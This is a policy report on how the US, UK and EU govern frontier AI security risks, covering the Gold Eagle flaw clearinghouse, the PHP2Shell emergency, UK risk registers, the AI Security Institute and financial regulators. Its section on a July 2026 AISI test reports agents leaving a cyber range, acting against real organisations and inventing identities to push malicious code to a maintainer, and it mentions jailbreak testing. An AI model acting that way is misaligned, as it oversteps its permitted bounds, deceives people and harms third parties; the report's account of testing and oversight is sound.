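The Year 2000 council had some of the same advantages, but it also had working groups to handle the details, and its problem would soon be over. AI developers, by contrast, will keep releasing new models long after February.

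Testing those models requires a permanent staff. Testers learn by comparing each model with the previous one, so they need consistent methods and good records over several years. They also need security clearances, suitable computers and the trust of companies handing over their most valuable property. A temporary group can't build all this in 120 days, and if it closes after its report, it can't check whether anyone followed its advice.

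The task force would therefore be most useful if it improved the permanent arrangements. It could name one office for developers to contact, publish the unclassified parts of the framework and give CISA a clear role. It could also ask Congress to put the testing scheme into law, because otherwise the next president could cancel it on the first day in office, as Trump did with Biden's AI order.

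## Gold Eagle: a clearinghouse for software flaws found by AI

Executive Order 14409 also directed the Treasury to set up a clearinghouse for software flaws, a body that collects reports from many sources, checks and ranks them, and passes them to the people who must act on them. The White House launched it as Gold Eagle in July 2026. Taking part is voluntary, and there is little public evidence yet of what it has achieved.

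### More flaws than anyone can repair

AI can find many software flaws, but people still have to check the reports, write fixes that don't break anything else and get users to install them. Much of this work falls on the maintainers of open-source software, which anyone can use and modify. Many of these maintainers are volunteers. If four researchers report the same flaw in different words, the maintainer may have to study all four reports to learn that they describe the same flaw.

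If researchers found 1,000 genuine flaws every week and programmers repaired 600, the backlog would grow by 400 a week, leaving 10,400 flaws unrepaired after 26 weeks. If researchers found twice as many and programmers still repaired 600 a week, the backlog would reach 36,400 over the same period.

Suppose that 50 of each week's 1,000 flaws are dangerous because they are easy to exploit and occur in widely used software. If programmers repair flaws in no particular order, about 520 of the 10,400 left over will be dangerous. If they repair the dangerous ones first, none of those will remain. Even a ranking that missed one dangerous flaw in five would leave only about 110. Flaws have to be found before anyone can rank them, but with a backlog this large, better ranking does more good than faster finding.

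### The mandate and the launch

Section 2(d) of the order, as printed in the Federal Register, gave the Treasury secretary 30 days to form the clearinghouse in consultation with the national cyber director, the NSA and CISA. It has three jobs:

- coordinate scanning, so that several teams don't search the same software while nobody searches the rest;
- find flaws and confirm that they are real;
- rank the repairs, and coordinate how people make and distribute them.

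The White House (2026) announced Gold Eagle on 14 July, 12 days after the deadline, and said the clearinghouse was already taking in and ranking flaws. The statement listed the Treasury, the Pentagon and CISA as partners but did not name any companies. In *Gold Eagle*, Stanciuc (2026) called the launch "light on how it actually works". Officials said the search for flaws would use closed models such as Mythos, according to The Record's *Trump administration unveils AI-supported clearinghouse for cyber vulnerabilities*. Anthropic has said it will take part.

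Anyone can report a flaw through an online platform called VINCE, according to Cybersecurity Dive. The government runs the platform with Carnegie Mellon University's Software Engineering Institute, and the main focus is open-source software.

Gold Eagle cannot require a company to report a flaw, a maintainer to fix it or a hospital to install the fix. CISA can set deadlines for civilian federal agencies, but that power predates the clearinghouse and does not cover private companies.

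### One flaw from discovery to repair

A researcher's AI might find a flaw in free software that reads uploaded documents. A hospital's booking system, a bank's loan website and the program a water company uses to monitor its pumps might all use that software.

The researcher first has to decide whom to tell. Dan Lorenc, who runs the software security firm Chainguard, told Cybersecurity Dive that he doubted anyone would see the clearinghouse as the first place to report a flaw. Most people will write to the maintainer, so the flaw may never reach Gold Eagle.

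If the report does reach VINCE, software analyses and ranks it for the CERT Coordination Center, the institute's team that has handled such reports since 1988. Analysts may then coordinate the disclosure. Katie Moussouris, who runs the consultancy Luta Security and has worked on vulnerability disclosure for many years, said the centre did not have the money for enough analysts, so reports could wait for weeks or months. Lorenc was less worried about verification, because organisations have become much better at telling real flaws from AI's false alarms.

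Ranking flaws requires knowing who uses the software, which can be hard. Many commercial products contain open-source code that their makers never documented, so the water company may not know it has the flaw. When attackers exploited Log4j, a free logging tool, in 2021, CISA and industry needed months to find and repair the affected products, according to CyberScoop's *White House details 'Gold Eagle' clearinghouse for AI cyber threats*.

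The maintainer is then notified privately and gets time to write a patch. Selected distributors may receive the patch early so that their customers can install it on the day of the announcement. Much of this process is informal. The PHP Foundation's *A guide for PHP project maintainers* (2026) includes a model reply for volunteers working in their spare time. It also notes that the private reporting tool on GitHub, a website where programmers share code, has no field for a disclosure date, so the maintainer and the researcher have to agree on one themselves.

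Everyone who knows about the flaw could leak it. If 50 organisations each had a 1% chance of doing so, the chance of at least one leak would be about 40%. Telling only five would cut the chance to about 5%, but far fewer users would have the patch ready on the first day. At the launch, officials were still building a system for sharing flaws without leaks.

Work on the patch can stall too, because a careless fix may break the hospital's booking system. But waiting is dangerous. The security firm Mandiant said in March that patches arrived an average of seven days after exploits.

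Finally, somebody has to install the patch. The bank may do it overnight, while the hospital waits for its supplier and the water company waits until it can safely stop the pumps. If the water company can't stop them, it needs other advice, such as to disconnect the program from the internet.

### Existing catalogues and rival schemes

Gold Eagle operates alongside two public catalogues of software flaws, according to SC Media's *White House launches AI-backed Gold Eagle initiative for cybersecurity vulnerability coordination*. Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures (CVE), which the nonprofit MITRE maintains with federal money, gives each flaw a number so that everyone can be sure they mean the same one. NIST's National Vulnerability Database adds details such as severity scores. CISA also keeps a list of flaws that attackers are already exploiting.

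These catalogues mostly describe flaws that are already public, while Gold Eagle is supposed to start earlier, when only a few people know about a flaw. It still needs the catalogues because their shared numbers make it easier to spot duplicates and tell users which patch to install. At a conference in March, technology companies' security leaders called the CVE system "weirdly fragile", according to American Banker's *A cyberdefense 'pillar' for banks faces 'existential crisis'* (2026). AI-driven threats and funding disputes have strained the system.

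At the launch, it was unclear how Gold Eagle connected to CISA's own programmes. The next day, CISA issued guidance on disclosing software flaws, jointly with the NSA and agencies from Britain, the Netherlands and Japan (Inside Privacy's *White House Launches Gold Eagle AI Cybersecurity Clearinghouse* (2026)).

Industry has built similar schemes. The Linux Foundation runs Akrites with support from Anthropic and Microsoft. Chainguard started Athena with partners including Cisco, Cloudflare and JPMorgan Chase, and IBM and its subsidiary Red Hat launched Lightwell. Lorenc expected "some flowchart about who you tell in what order", but volunteer maintainers may not have time to study one.

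### Management, money and secrecy

The Treasury manages Gold Eagle, and a team of government and industry engineers is supposed to rank and repair the flaws. At the launch, the administration did not say who would run the scheme day to day. The White House said it used existing federal resources, and the order makes all its measures subject to money Congress has already approved. Neither announcement included a new budget.

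A collection of unrepaired flaws in important software would be valuable to a spy or a criminal. Moussouris called it "a juicy target" and asked why anyone would attack more than a thousand software projects separately if one break-in could reveal all their flaws. The agencies involved have had security problems. According to Luta Security, keys to CISA's cloud accounts were in a public code repository for six months. FinCEN, the Treasury's financial crime unit, had a cyber incident in November (Federal News Network's *Treasury FinCEN systems latest to be hit by cyber incident* (2026)). Neither case has any known connection to Gold Eagle, but both give companies a reason to ask how it protects the information they send.

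Companies also worry about legal trouble. *The catch in Trump's new bank cybersecurity hub* (Pape, 2026) reports a lawyer's warning that banks sending flaws to Gold Eagle could expose themselves to regulators or lawsuits. This is more awkward because the Treasury, which leads Gold Eagle, also includes the supervisor of national banks. Shane Barney, a former federal security chief, said there was little detail about how the scheme would protect contributors (GovCIO Media & Research, *Gold Eagle Aims to Bring 'Machine Speed' to Cyber Defense*).

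Gold Eagle relies on the 2015 information-sharing law for such protection. A senior official said at the launch that "this effort is fundamentally challenged" unless the law is renewed. Congress has so far agreed only to short extensions.

There are no public figures for how many reports Gold Eagle has received, how many duplicates it has removed or how many repairs it has sped up. Moussouris advised the government in August to record a baseline, "or nobody will ever know if this helped". One useful baseline could be the average number of days between a report and a patch, which would not reveal any individual flaw.

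### The PHP emergency of October 2026

PHP runs on about 70% of websites, and in October its maintainers had to fix two critical flaws under great pressure. An outside audit had found one of them in 2024. At the time, nobody knew how to use it to take over a server, and each possible fix risked breaking existing software or creating a new weakness. PHP's security team works by consensus, and work on the fix stalled and restarted for months, according to *PHP says AI review of critical bugs first sparked alarm in August* (Greig, 2026).

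On 11 August 2026 a researcher at the security firm Calif reported both flaws. Calif credited another researcher with the original discovery. Calif had found the flaws through Patch the Planet, an OpenAI programme that gives open-source projects access to restricted cybersecurity models (Krazit (2026), in *How the security community found the PHP flaws*). OpenAI and the security firms Wiz and Trail of Bits also found them in their own audits, so several finders reported the same flaws.

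*PHP2Shell* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI said frontier AI had found the flaws before attackers did. This claim leaves out the 2024 audit. AI probably contributed more by helping researchers show what an attacker could do with flaws that had seemed harmless. A 2024 ranking would likely have put the first flaw low on the list, so a clearinghouse has to revise old rankings as AI gets better at writing exploits.

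The PHP Foundation, a nonprofit that pays people to work on the language, made the repair its top priority. It gave distributors the patch in advance and planned to announce everything on 22 October. The flaw stayed secret for almost ten weeks, until rumours appeared on social media on 19 October. Calif then mistakenly published a video of its exploit working and deleted it, but copies spread. A forum user who helped start the leak later said they had not known about the restrictions, according to Tom's Hardware's *Devastated forum user who accidentally broke the PHP news embargo comes clean*.

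The foundation moved the release forward to 21 October. Before the release was ready, Chainguard published software containing the patch, which let attackers study it while most PHP users were waiting for it. Lorenc said reports of attacks justified publishing early. Barnes (2026), in *Chainguard Broke the php2shell Embargo*, replied that the reports did not hold up.

The evidence is mixed. *PHP2Shell Exploitation Started Days Before Patches* (Arghire, 2026) reported attempts as early as 17 October, but the foundation checked exploits circulating the evening before the release and found none that worked. Even if Lorenc was right about the attacks, publishing early protected Chainguard's customers while putting everyone else at greater risk. The early publication is also a bad sign for voluntary coordination, since Chainguard runs a coordination scheme itself.

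Hundreds of websites, including European government sites, went offline on 21 October (Cerrudo (2026), in *PHP Vulnerability Fallout After European Government Websites Go Offline*). CISA and the NSA (2026) urged everyone to install the patches. CISA later gave federal agencies until 29 October to fix the flaws (DiMolfetta (2026), in *Federal agencies have until Thursday to fix website security flaws*).

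The internet company Cloudflare counted millions of attempted attacks, according to *PHP flaws draw millions of hacking attempts amid global push for fixes* (DiMolfetta, 2026). The count is a poor measure of damage because an attempt can be just an automated probe of a server that is already safe. The most specific report of harm is *PHP2Shell breach hits US government-linked network* (Corvin, 2026), which says that hackers linked to China compromised 24 firewalls in four countries and reached a network connected to the US government.

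On 30 October, *PHP had a rough week for security, but the pain isn't over* (Whittaker, 2026) concluded that the world had largely averted a wave of mass hacks. By December, *PHP2Shell postmortem* (Irei, 2026) was asking whether the industry had overreacted. As with the Year 2000 repairs, the lack of a disaster doesn't settle the question, because the attacks might have been much worse if fewer people had hurried. But hurrying also caused problems, such as the failure of the NSA's classified network after technicians patched PHP.

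The security group Cisco Talos estimated that about half of vulnerable PHP systems might never get a patch, partly because the PHP project no longer updates older versions. In November researchers disclosed a related flaw that reopened the same route for attackers (Arghire (2026), in *phpAfterShell Vulnerability Revives PHP2Shell's Attack Path*).

Gold Eagle has no recorded role in the handling of these flaws, although it had been running for four weeks when Calif made its report and was meant to help widely used open-source software such as PHP. The PHP Foundation, Calif and OpenAI dealt with the flaws through their own contacts, and CISA and the NSA issued the official warnings. Gold Eagle's work is confidential, so it may have helped privately.

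A bigger role for Gold Eagle might not have prevented the leaks, since the Treasury's involvement would not make forum users keep an embargo they had never heard of. Gold Eagle might have helped more in August, by recognising that several teams had found the same flaws and by lending engineers to the PHP Foundation. The foundation had received a grant for a wider security team only in May (PHP Foundation, 2026). After the emergency, it asked companies that depend on PHP to pay for the language's security, according to Constantin (2026, *A structural failure*).

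### The doubts and the case for ranking

Alex Stamos, security chief at Corridor, an AI coding security firm, told Cybersecurity Dive that "there's no need for the government to step in here" because companies were already doing the work well. He would rather rebuild CISA, which Congress made responsible for warning people about flaws. Moussouris objected to the Treasury taking the lead because researchers and maintainers have spent decades building trust with the CERT Coordination Center and CISA. The Treasury has no such relationships, although it does know the big banks, which were among the first to use Mythos.

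Stamos has a point about finding and repairing flaws in open-source software. The PHP case shows that companies can do both without Gold Eagle, even if they are less reliable at keeping secrets. Coordinating scanning worldwide also seems unrealistic because, as Moussouris pointed out, researchers outside the scheme will keep scanning whatever they like. She thought it was more realistic to stop federal agencies from duplicating each other's scans.

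The case for a ranking service is stronger. A large bank has a team that can work out which of this week's flaws matter to it. A rural hospital may have one technician, who also has other duties. If that technician can install five patches a week and suppliers announce 40, choosing the wrong five could leave the hospital open to an attack that stops surgery, but rushing to install all 40 could also disrupt it. A good ranking would identify the five that can't wait and leave time to test the rest.

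The government has information that helps with this. Intelligence agencies may know that a foreign state is targeting water companies, and the FBI may know which flaw a criminal gang has been using against hospitals. A company that sells security software might know neither. Lorenc has doubts about other parts of the scheme, but he said that telling people about a flaw and what they can do about it was "a really important role for the government". CISA has called for "ruthless prioritization", according to *AI-Driven Vulnerability Sharing* (2026), by the law firm Wiley.

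For a small operator, the most useful product would probably be a short weekly list for its sector. The list should name affected products as they appear on the operator's equipment, rather than the open-source code inside them, and explain what to do when there is no patch or when installing one would mean stopping the pumps. Gold Eagle could also tell users of unsupported software about repairs other users have written, which would help with some of the old PHP systems.

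This requires enough analysts to keep the list accurate and someone to get it to thousands of small organisations, but Gold Eagle doesn't have to receive every report or give orders. The order separately tells CISA to help rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities get security tools, so CISA could use the same contacts to deliver the list, though it would have to do so despite its staff losses.

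## The United Kingdom: lead departments, the AI Security Institute and the Bank of England

Britain scores the likelihood and harm of most national risks and publishes the results. The American sector agencies did not manage to do this for AI in 2024. Britain's finance ministry, HM Treasury, can place cloud companies under the supervision of financial regulators. But no British body has a general power to prevent the release of a frontier model, and government testers get access to unreleased models only if the developers agree.

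### How Britain ranks its risks

The UK government keeps a classified National Security Risk Assessment. It published the public version, the *National Risk Register 2026*, on 14 July 2026.

According to the UK government's *A Guide to the 2026 National Risk Register* (2026), officials write a *reasonable worst-case scenario* for each danger, which is the worst version that is still plausible. They then score its likelihood and impact from 1 to 5. A likelihood score of 1 means a chance below 0.2%, and a 5 means above 25%. The impact score covers seven kinds of harm, including harm to people, essential services, the economy and security. Experts from industry, charities and universities then challenge the results.

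The register covers 95 risks. A pandemic from an unknown disease scores 4 for likelihood and 5 for impact. A national power cut would be equally catastrophic but is less likely. Anyone planning for both can see and challenge how the government compares them.

The scores are less comparable than they look, because officials estimate the chance of an attack over two years and the chance of an accident over five. If the danger stays constant, a cyberattack with a 10% chance over two years has about a 23% chance over five, but it gets the same likelihood score as a flood with a 10% chance over five years.

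### Where AI appears

The UK government treats AI as a *chronic risk*, a long-term challenge that gradually damages the economy, security or way of life. It lists 26 of these risks in its *Chronic risks analysis* and assesses them using a separate method. AI has no likelihood score of its own, but officials responsible for sudden dangers, such as cyberattacks, must show how AI could make those dangers worse.

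The 2026 register also added several risks that AI could affect. One is a "digital resilience failure", based partly on the global IT outage of July 2024, when a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed millions of computers. Two others concern data infrastructure. Another is a cyberattack on a water company. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *Government Updates UK’s National Risk Register with Cyber Warnings*, officials gave this a 5–25% chance and a moderate impact, meaning up to 200 deaths and a cost of hundreds of millions of pounds.

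Spreading AI across other risks is practical because a hospital needs the same backup systems whether a person or a model wrote the exploit. But this approach can hide a change that affects many risks at once. Suppose AI doubled the chance of each of ten independent cyberattacks from 6% to 12%. All ten would keep their likelihood score of 4, so the register would look the same, but the chance of at least one attack would rise from 46% to 72%.

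The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT), which is responsible for AI policy, keeps its own AI risk register. Dan Jarvis, a Cabinet Office minister, told Parliament in February 2026 that the register includes scenarios in which people lose control of an AI system. Such a loss of control could affect every department.

### Lead departments and the Covid-19 Inquiry

Each risk in the national register has a *lead government department*, as the health minister Smyth (2025) explained in *Department of Health and Social Care*. For example, the energy department leads on a national power cut and the health department leads on pandemics.

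In July 2024 the public inquiry into Britain's handling of Covid-19, chaired by the former judge Heather Hallett, concluded that this model was "fundamentally unsuited" to emergencies that affect the whole country. The UK Covid-19 Inquiry's *Module 1 Full Report* (2024) gives four reasons:

- A pandemic also causes social and economic crises, so a single department cannot own the risk.
- Coordinating every other department is too big a job for one that also has its normal work to do.
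- Preparing involves trade-offs that a lead department cannot settle. The health department might want health facilities at the border, but it would need the Home Office to build them, and the trade department might reasonably object.
- Emergencies cross the borders between England, Scotland, Wales and Northern Ireland, so a department at the centre has to work with all their governments.

The inquiry also found too many committees, with overlapping jobs and serious gaps between them. Emma Reed, a health official whose duties included pandemic preparedness, testified that nobody had discussed quarantine or contact tracing with her.

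Hallett recommended abolishing the lead-department model for such emergencies and putting the Cabinet Office, which has the prime minister's authority behind it, in charge of preparing for them. She also wanted a single committee of ministers, chaired by the prime minister or deputy prime minister.

Ministers refused to abolish the lead department model, according to Civil Service World's *Ministers sidestep ‘most important’ recommendation from first Covid Inquiry report*. In a July 2025 update, the UK government (2025) argued that lead departments have the expertise and contacts in their sectors. In a national power cut, the energy department would work with the grid operator to restore supply, while other departments dealt with hospitals and schools. Moving the energy department's job to the centre of government could confuse people about whom to call.

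The government did strengthen the role of the Cabinet Office, which now shares the lead on every risk to the whole system. Internal plans for each catastrophic risk include suggestions for when the Cabinet Office should take over the response. Unresolved issues go to the National Security Council (Resilience), a committee of ministers. The Chancellor of the Duchy of Lancaster, a senior Cabinet Office minister, chairs it, rather than the prime minister or deputy prime minister.

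This compromise suits a power cut better than an AI failure. Electricity has an obvious lead department and a single national grid operator. If a widely used AI model began giving dangerous answers in hospitals, banks and local councils, DSIT would know most about the model, but other departments would know what might happen if people stopped using it. Sharing the lead does not settle who decides whether to switch the model off. A 2022 government review had already found that the lead-department approach "can stall" in new kinds of crisis that do not fit one department.

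In February 2026, an MP asked how the government coordinates its preparations for a loss of control over AI. Kanishka Narayan, a DSIT minister, pointed to research by the AI Security Institute. Research can show how likely a loss of control is, but someone else still has to run the response. The government has since asked for views on its coming review of the Civil Contingencies Act 2004, the legal framework for emergencies (UK government, 2026). The review is a chance to clarify who would be in charge.

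### The AI Security Institute

The AI Security Institute (AISI) is part of DSIT. The government founded it in 2023 as the AI Safety Institute and renamed it in 2025 to emphasise security. No statute protects it, so a future minister could reshape or close it.

The institute has no general legal right to examine a model. Developers give it access by agreement, sometimes before release and with some safety filters switched off, and get free expert testing in return. A team led by Xander Davies, which tries to defeat models' safeguards, got hacking tips from OpenAI's newest chatbot in about six hours, according to The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026).

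AISI works with the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), the part of the intelligence agency GCHQ that helps organisations defend themselves. Broadly, AISI measures what models can do, and the NCSC advises companies and public bodies on how to respond. The American order gives both jobs to the NSA, which designates models and also wants to use them. DSIT has its own conflict of interest, because it is also supposed to help the AI industry grow.

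### The testing incident of July 2026

In late July 2026 the institute compared two *cyber ranges*, simulated computer networks it uses to test hacking ability. It gave AI agents a challenge, such as finding a protected piece of data, and let them work on it over many steps. Seven models made 122 attempts in total. To measure the most the agents could do, the testers gave them internet access and turned off the developers' misuse filters.

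On 28 July the institute's security team noticed unusual data leaving one of the test systems. Some agents had gone beyond the simulation and acted against real people and organisations. In the worst case, an agent tried to put malicious code into a public software project and invented identities to persuade a maintainer to accept it, but the maintainer refused. The institute stopped the tests within about an hour and later found no evidence of real-world harm, according to AISI's *Incident Report* (2026).

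| Model | Attempts | Attempts with unauthorised actions | Unauthorised actions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | 43 | 9 | 17 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 35 | 1 | 2 |
| Five other models | 44 | 0 | 0 |

Most of the actions belonged to one line of activity, and later agents found and used material that an earlier one had left online. Because the attempts influenced each other, the results do not show that Mythos 5 misbehaves about a fifth of the time. In some attempts, a mistake in the instructions also made the agent believe that it could not solve the task without going outside the permitted area, but agents sometimes did this even with correct instructions. AISI could not tell how far the agents understood that they were dealing with real people.

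The institute accepted part of the blame. It had judged open internet access an acceptable risk for earlier models and did not review that decision quickly enough as models improved. It also had no system for monitoring the agents as they worked, and nobody noticed the behaviour until three days after it began on 25 July. The institute promised to limit internet access more tightly, monitor agents live and design tests on the assumption that a capable model may ignore its boundaries.

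According to a reader's summary posted under Schneier (2026), *More Incidents of AIs Going Rogue in Cybersecurity Challenges*, the NCSC, the model developers, a government cyber coordination centre and CAISI, the American testing centre, joined the response. The institute also worked with GitHub, which hosted the software project, to remove what the agents had left there. Ollie Whitehouse, the NCSC's technology chief, called the incident a reminder of the risks of AI (Infosecurity Magazine's *Frontier Models Engage in Unsanctioned Behavior During Testing*).

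The incident was public by 6 August (Dunton, 2026, *AI Security Institute flags ‘unsanctioned incident’ during cyber testing*). The institute plans to have METR, an independent research group, review what happened. It deserves credit for publishing its own mistakes so quickly, but an official tester should not decide whether outsiders hear about mistakes like this that it has made.

### The Bank of England's view of AI

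The Bank of England's Financial Policy Committee looks for dangers to the whole financial system. It can direct regulators to use certain tools, such as limits on risky mortgage lending, and can make recommendations on much else. In April 2025 it set out four ways in which AI could threaten financial stability. American regulators share three of these concerns: trading with AI, dependence on the same suppliers, and cyberattacks. The fourth is that banks and insurers could rely on AI for important decisions, such as whom to lend to.

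A year later the committee concluded that financial firms were not yet using advanced AI in ways that threatened the whole system, although the risk could grow rapidly. It asked for more work on AI agents in payments and markets. The Bank's deputy governor, Breeden (2026), described these findings in *Response to TSC inquiry report on AI in financial services*, a letter dated 1 April. Six days later Anthropic announced Mythos. The committee had correctly identified the danger of cyberattacks, but assessing how banks use AI could reveal little about how quickly attackers would benefit from it.

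The Bank also works on AI with industry. A taskforce of financial authorities and companies has written two severe but plausible scenarios of attackers using AI, for firms to test their defences against. The taskforce has also published a model for dividing responsibility for security between banks and AI suppliers. For example, if a bank's AI assistant revealed customers' records, the cause could be a weakness in the supplier's systems or the bank's decision to give the assistant too much access. It helps if the bank and the supplier agree beforehand who has to prevent each of these problems.

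The Bank is also working with other countries on simulations of AI trading agents, to find out when they might all sell at once. Since Mythos, it has published practical advice under a Frontier AI Information Sharing Forum, including an article on building software that keeps a frontier model under control while the model helps defend a network.

### Supervising the suppliers

A *critical third party* is a supplier whose failure could disrupt many financial firms at once. Parliament created powers over such suppliers in 2023, and the detailed rules took effect in January 2025. HM Treasury decides which suppliers to designate, usually on the regulators' recommendation. It must first consult the regulators and the supplier, according to HM Treasury (2024).

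The first four designations took effect on 13 July 2026 and covered companies belonging to Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Oracle, all of which sell cloud computing. On 17 November HM Treasury added BlackRock, Bloomberg, Bottomline, Broadridge and Form3 (Wraight, 2026, *Treasury designates BlackRock, Bloomberg and three more firms as critical third parties*). None of the nine is primarily an AI developer like Anthropic or OpenAI, but Breeden confirmed by letter that HM Treasury could designate an AI supplier if its failure would threaten financial stability.

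The Bank, the Prudential Regulation Authority (the part of the Bank that supervises banks and insurers) and the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) share the supervision. Designated companies must manage the risks to their critical services and communicate promptly with regulators and customers during a serious incident, according to the FCA's *UK financial regulators to begin overseeing Critical Third Parties announced by Treasury* (2026). They must also follow six general rules similar to those for financial firms (Pinsent Masons' *Cloud provider designations ‘bring UK critical third parties regime to life’*). The regulators are consulting until 19 January 2027 on how to recover the cost of this work (Financial News' *Regulators seek views on how to recover cost of overseeing cloud providers* (2026)).

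British regulators can now ask Amazon directly what would happen if one of its data centres failed, instead of asking 50 banks what Amazon has told each of them. America's financial stability council cannot designate Amazon for similar oversight, because it can designate only companies that are mainly financial.

Supervision covers only particular services to the financial sector, so it does not automatically reach every AI model that Google or Microsoft sells. The regulators' strongest sanction is to restrict a supplier from serving financial firms, but this is hard to use because cutting banks off from their main cloud provider could cause the disruption regulators want to prevent. They will probably rely instead on gathering information, issuing directions and criticising suppliers publicly.

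Banks remain responsible for managing their own suppliers, even after a supplier is designated. A bank still needs a plan for losing its cloud provider, and some companies have built one into their systems. Form3, which processes payments, runs on several clouds at once so that it can keep working if one fails.

### The Treasury Committee's criticism

The Treasury Committee's *Artificial intelligence in financial services* (2026), published on 20 January, accused the financial authorities of taking a "wait and see" approach to AI. HM Treasury had not yet designated any suppliers, and the MPs said it was unclear why the department had been "so slow to use the new powers".

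They also worried that firms did not know how existing rules applied to AI, according to Mortgage Solutions' *Regulators and govt are not doing enough to manage AI risks* (2026). They wanted the Bank and the FCA to run AI-specific stress tests, and HM Treasury to designate the major AI and cloud suppliers by the end of the year.

HM Treasury, the Bank and the FCA all rejected the "wait and see" label in replies that the committee published on 16 April. They argued that existing rules covered AI and said they would act in proportion to the risk (Financial Institutions News' *Regulators reject AI “wait and see” criticism* (2026)). HM Treasury agreed with the committee that safe use of AI offered large benefits (Regulation Tomorrow's *TSC publishes regulator responses to its report on AI in financial services* (2026)). Breeden listed years of surveys, discussion papers and meetings with firms,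 and said the Bank would act when justified.

Both sides were partly right. The Bank had studied AI for years, and general rules can cover new technology without constant rewriting. But studying a risk does not by itself reduce it, and no supplier was under direct supervision when the MPs complained. Within six months, HM Treasury met much of the MPs' demand by designating the cloud companies. Mythos may have added to the urgency, although officials were already gathering evidence for the designations.

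The Bank of England will include frontier AI in its 2027 operational resilience test, which examines how firms would cope with a serious cyberattack and the loss of services. It is also preparing an exercise on how financial authorities would coordinate during several cyber incidents at once, according to Business Quarter's *Bank plans frontier AI stress test* (2026). The exercise could show, for instance, whether two regulators would give the same cloud company conflicting instructions.

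The MPs had asked for tests of market shocks caused by AI, such as many trading agents selling together, but the 2027 test deals with a different problem. The Bank's simulations and economic scenarios may eventually help with market shocks, but they do not yet require individual firms to show they could survive one.

### The Cyber Security and Resilience Bill

Outside finance, the government's main proposal for suppliers is the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill. Ministers introduced it in November 2025, and the House of Commons approved it in principle in January 2026 before sending it to a committee. The bill would update rules from 2018 that cover services such as energy, transport, health and water.

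The bill as introduced makes several changes:

- Data centres with a capacity of at least 1 megawatt must manage cyber risks and report serious incidents. The threshold is 10 megawatts for a company that runs a data centre only for itself.
- Larger companies that manage other organisations' IT come under similar rules, because one break-in could give an attacker access to all their customers.
- Regulators can designate a critical supplier to an essential service. One example might be a laboratory that analyses hospitals' blood tests.
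- Organisations must give their regulator and the NCSC a first warning of a serious incident within 24 hours and a full report within 72 hours.
- The technology secretary can order regulators and companies to act when national security is at risk.

The data centre threshold is far below the 50 megawatts in the proposed American grid rules, although those rules address a different danger. The reporting duty may matter more than the threshold, because if a hospital, a power company and a data centre all reported similar attacks on the same day, the NCSC could recognise a common cause that no single regulator would see.

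The bill does not regulate frontier models themselves. It could cover a developer that runs a data centre or becomes a designated supplier, but it would not require that developer to let AISI test a model before release.

### Who knows and who can decide

British bodies share more information about AI than their separate responsibilities suggest, although the power to act is more divided. AISI works with the NCSC on cyber threats and with the Bank on the risks that AI agents pose to financial stability. HM Treasury's designations depend on evidence from the regulators, and the Cabinet Office collects risk assessments from every department.

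| Body | What it can find out | What it can order |
|---|---|---|
| AISI | What an unreleased model can do, if the developer agrees | Nothing outside its own tests |
| NCSC | Attacks and software flaws, through intelligence and reports | Nothing; it advises |
| Cabinet Office | The plans and risk assessments of other departments | It coordinates and takes disputes to ministers |
| Lead departments and sector regulators | Conditions in their own sectors | Whatever the law for each sector allows |
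| HM Treasury | Evidence about suppliers to finance | Designation of a critical third party |
| The Bank and the FCA | The condition of financial firms and designated suppliers | Binding requirements, but only for finance |

Suppose AISI found that a model due for release in a month could cheaply break into hospital networks. It would tell the developer and could alert the NCSC, which could prepare advice for hospitals. The Bank could ask financial firms to check their systems. But AISI might not be allowed to name the model, because developers share unreleased products in confidence. The health department would then have to decide how much surgery to postpone for urgent network repairs without knowing exactly what threat hospitals faced.

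The National Security Council (Resilience) could settle a dispute between British departments about those repairs. Ministers could ask an American developer to postpone the release, but the council could not force it to. The American government has more leverage, and its June order to Anthropic also cut off British users' access to Fable 5.

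## The European Union: one AI failure under several laws

European Union (EU) law can require a developer to let officials see an unreleased frontier model, whereas British officials can see one only if its developer agrees. Since 2 August 2026 the European Commission, the EU's executive, has been able to demand information about the most advanced models, test them and fine their developers. When AI fails inside a bank or a power company, several other EU laws may apply. Each has its own reporting deadlines and authorities, and nobody automatically receives all the reports.

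### What each law protects

Four laws matter most:

- The *AI Act* of 2024 protects people's health, safety and fundamental rights. It puts duties on companies that sell AI and on some that use it.
- *NIS2*, a 2022 law on network security, requires medium-sized and large organisations in 18 sectors, including energy and health, to manage cyber risks and report significant incidents.
- The *Critical Entities Resilience Directive*, also from 2022, protects essential services against other dangers, such as floods, sabotage and accidents. Governments had until 17 July 2026 to decide which companies it covers.
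- *DORA*, the Digital Operational Resilience Act, has applied since January 2025. It covers the technology that banks, insurers and other financial firms depend on.

The AI Act and DORA apply directly in every member state. The other two are directives, which each country has to turn into its own law, so a Spanish power company and a Polish one may report to different kinds of authority on different forms.

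Member states keep their powers over national security. The AI Act does not affect those powers, and it exempts AI used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes, according to the text in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 2*. If a foreign state sabotaged a bank's AI, the bank would still have to report the outage, but a national intelligence service that knew the attacker's identity could withhold it from the Commission.

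### Systemic risk and high risk in the AI Act

In the AI Act, as the European Commission's *Article 3* defines it, *systemic risk* covers only risks specific to the most capable general-purpose models. Such a risk must have a significant impact on the EU market, either because the models reach so many people or because they could harm public health, safety, security, fundamental rights or society as a whole. It must also be able to spread widely through the products that other companies build on the models. This differs from the term's meaning in finance, where it refers to trouble that spreads until the whole system fails.

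According to the European Commission's *Article 51*, officials presume that a model is capable enough if its training took more than 10²⁵ calculations, a tenth of the threshold in President Biden's 2023 order. A common rule of thumb estimates this number by multiplying the number of weights in a model by the number of word fragments in its training data, and then by six. A model with 100 billion weights and 15 trillion fragments needs about 9 × 10²⁴ calculations, just under the threshold. With 20 trillion fragments, it needs about 1.2 × 10²⁵, which is over the threshold. The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold, on its own initiative or after an alert from its scientific panel.

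Developers of these models have to test them, reduce systemic risks, protect the models from theft and report serious incidents. The rules would not cover a small credit-scoring model that nearly every bank in Europe used, although its failure could be a systemic risk in the financial sense.

The act deals with such products through a separate category, *high-risk* systems, which is based on what the AI is for. AI that judges whether a person should get a loan is high-risk, while AI that detects financial fraud is not. AI is also high-risk when used as a safety component in critical digital infrastructure, road traffic, or the supply of electricity, gas, heating or water.

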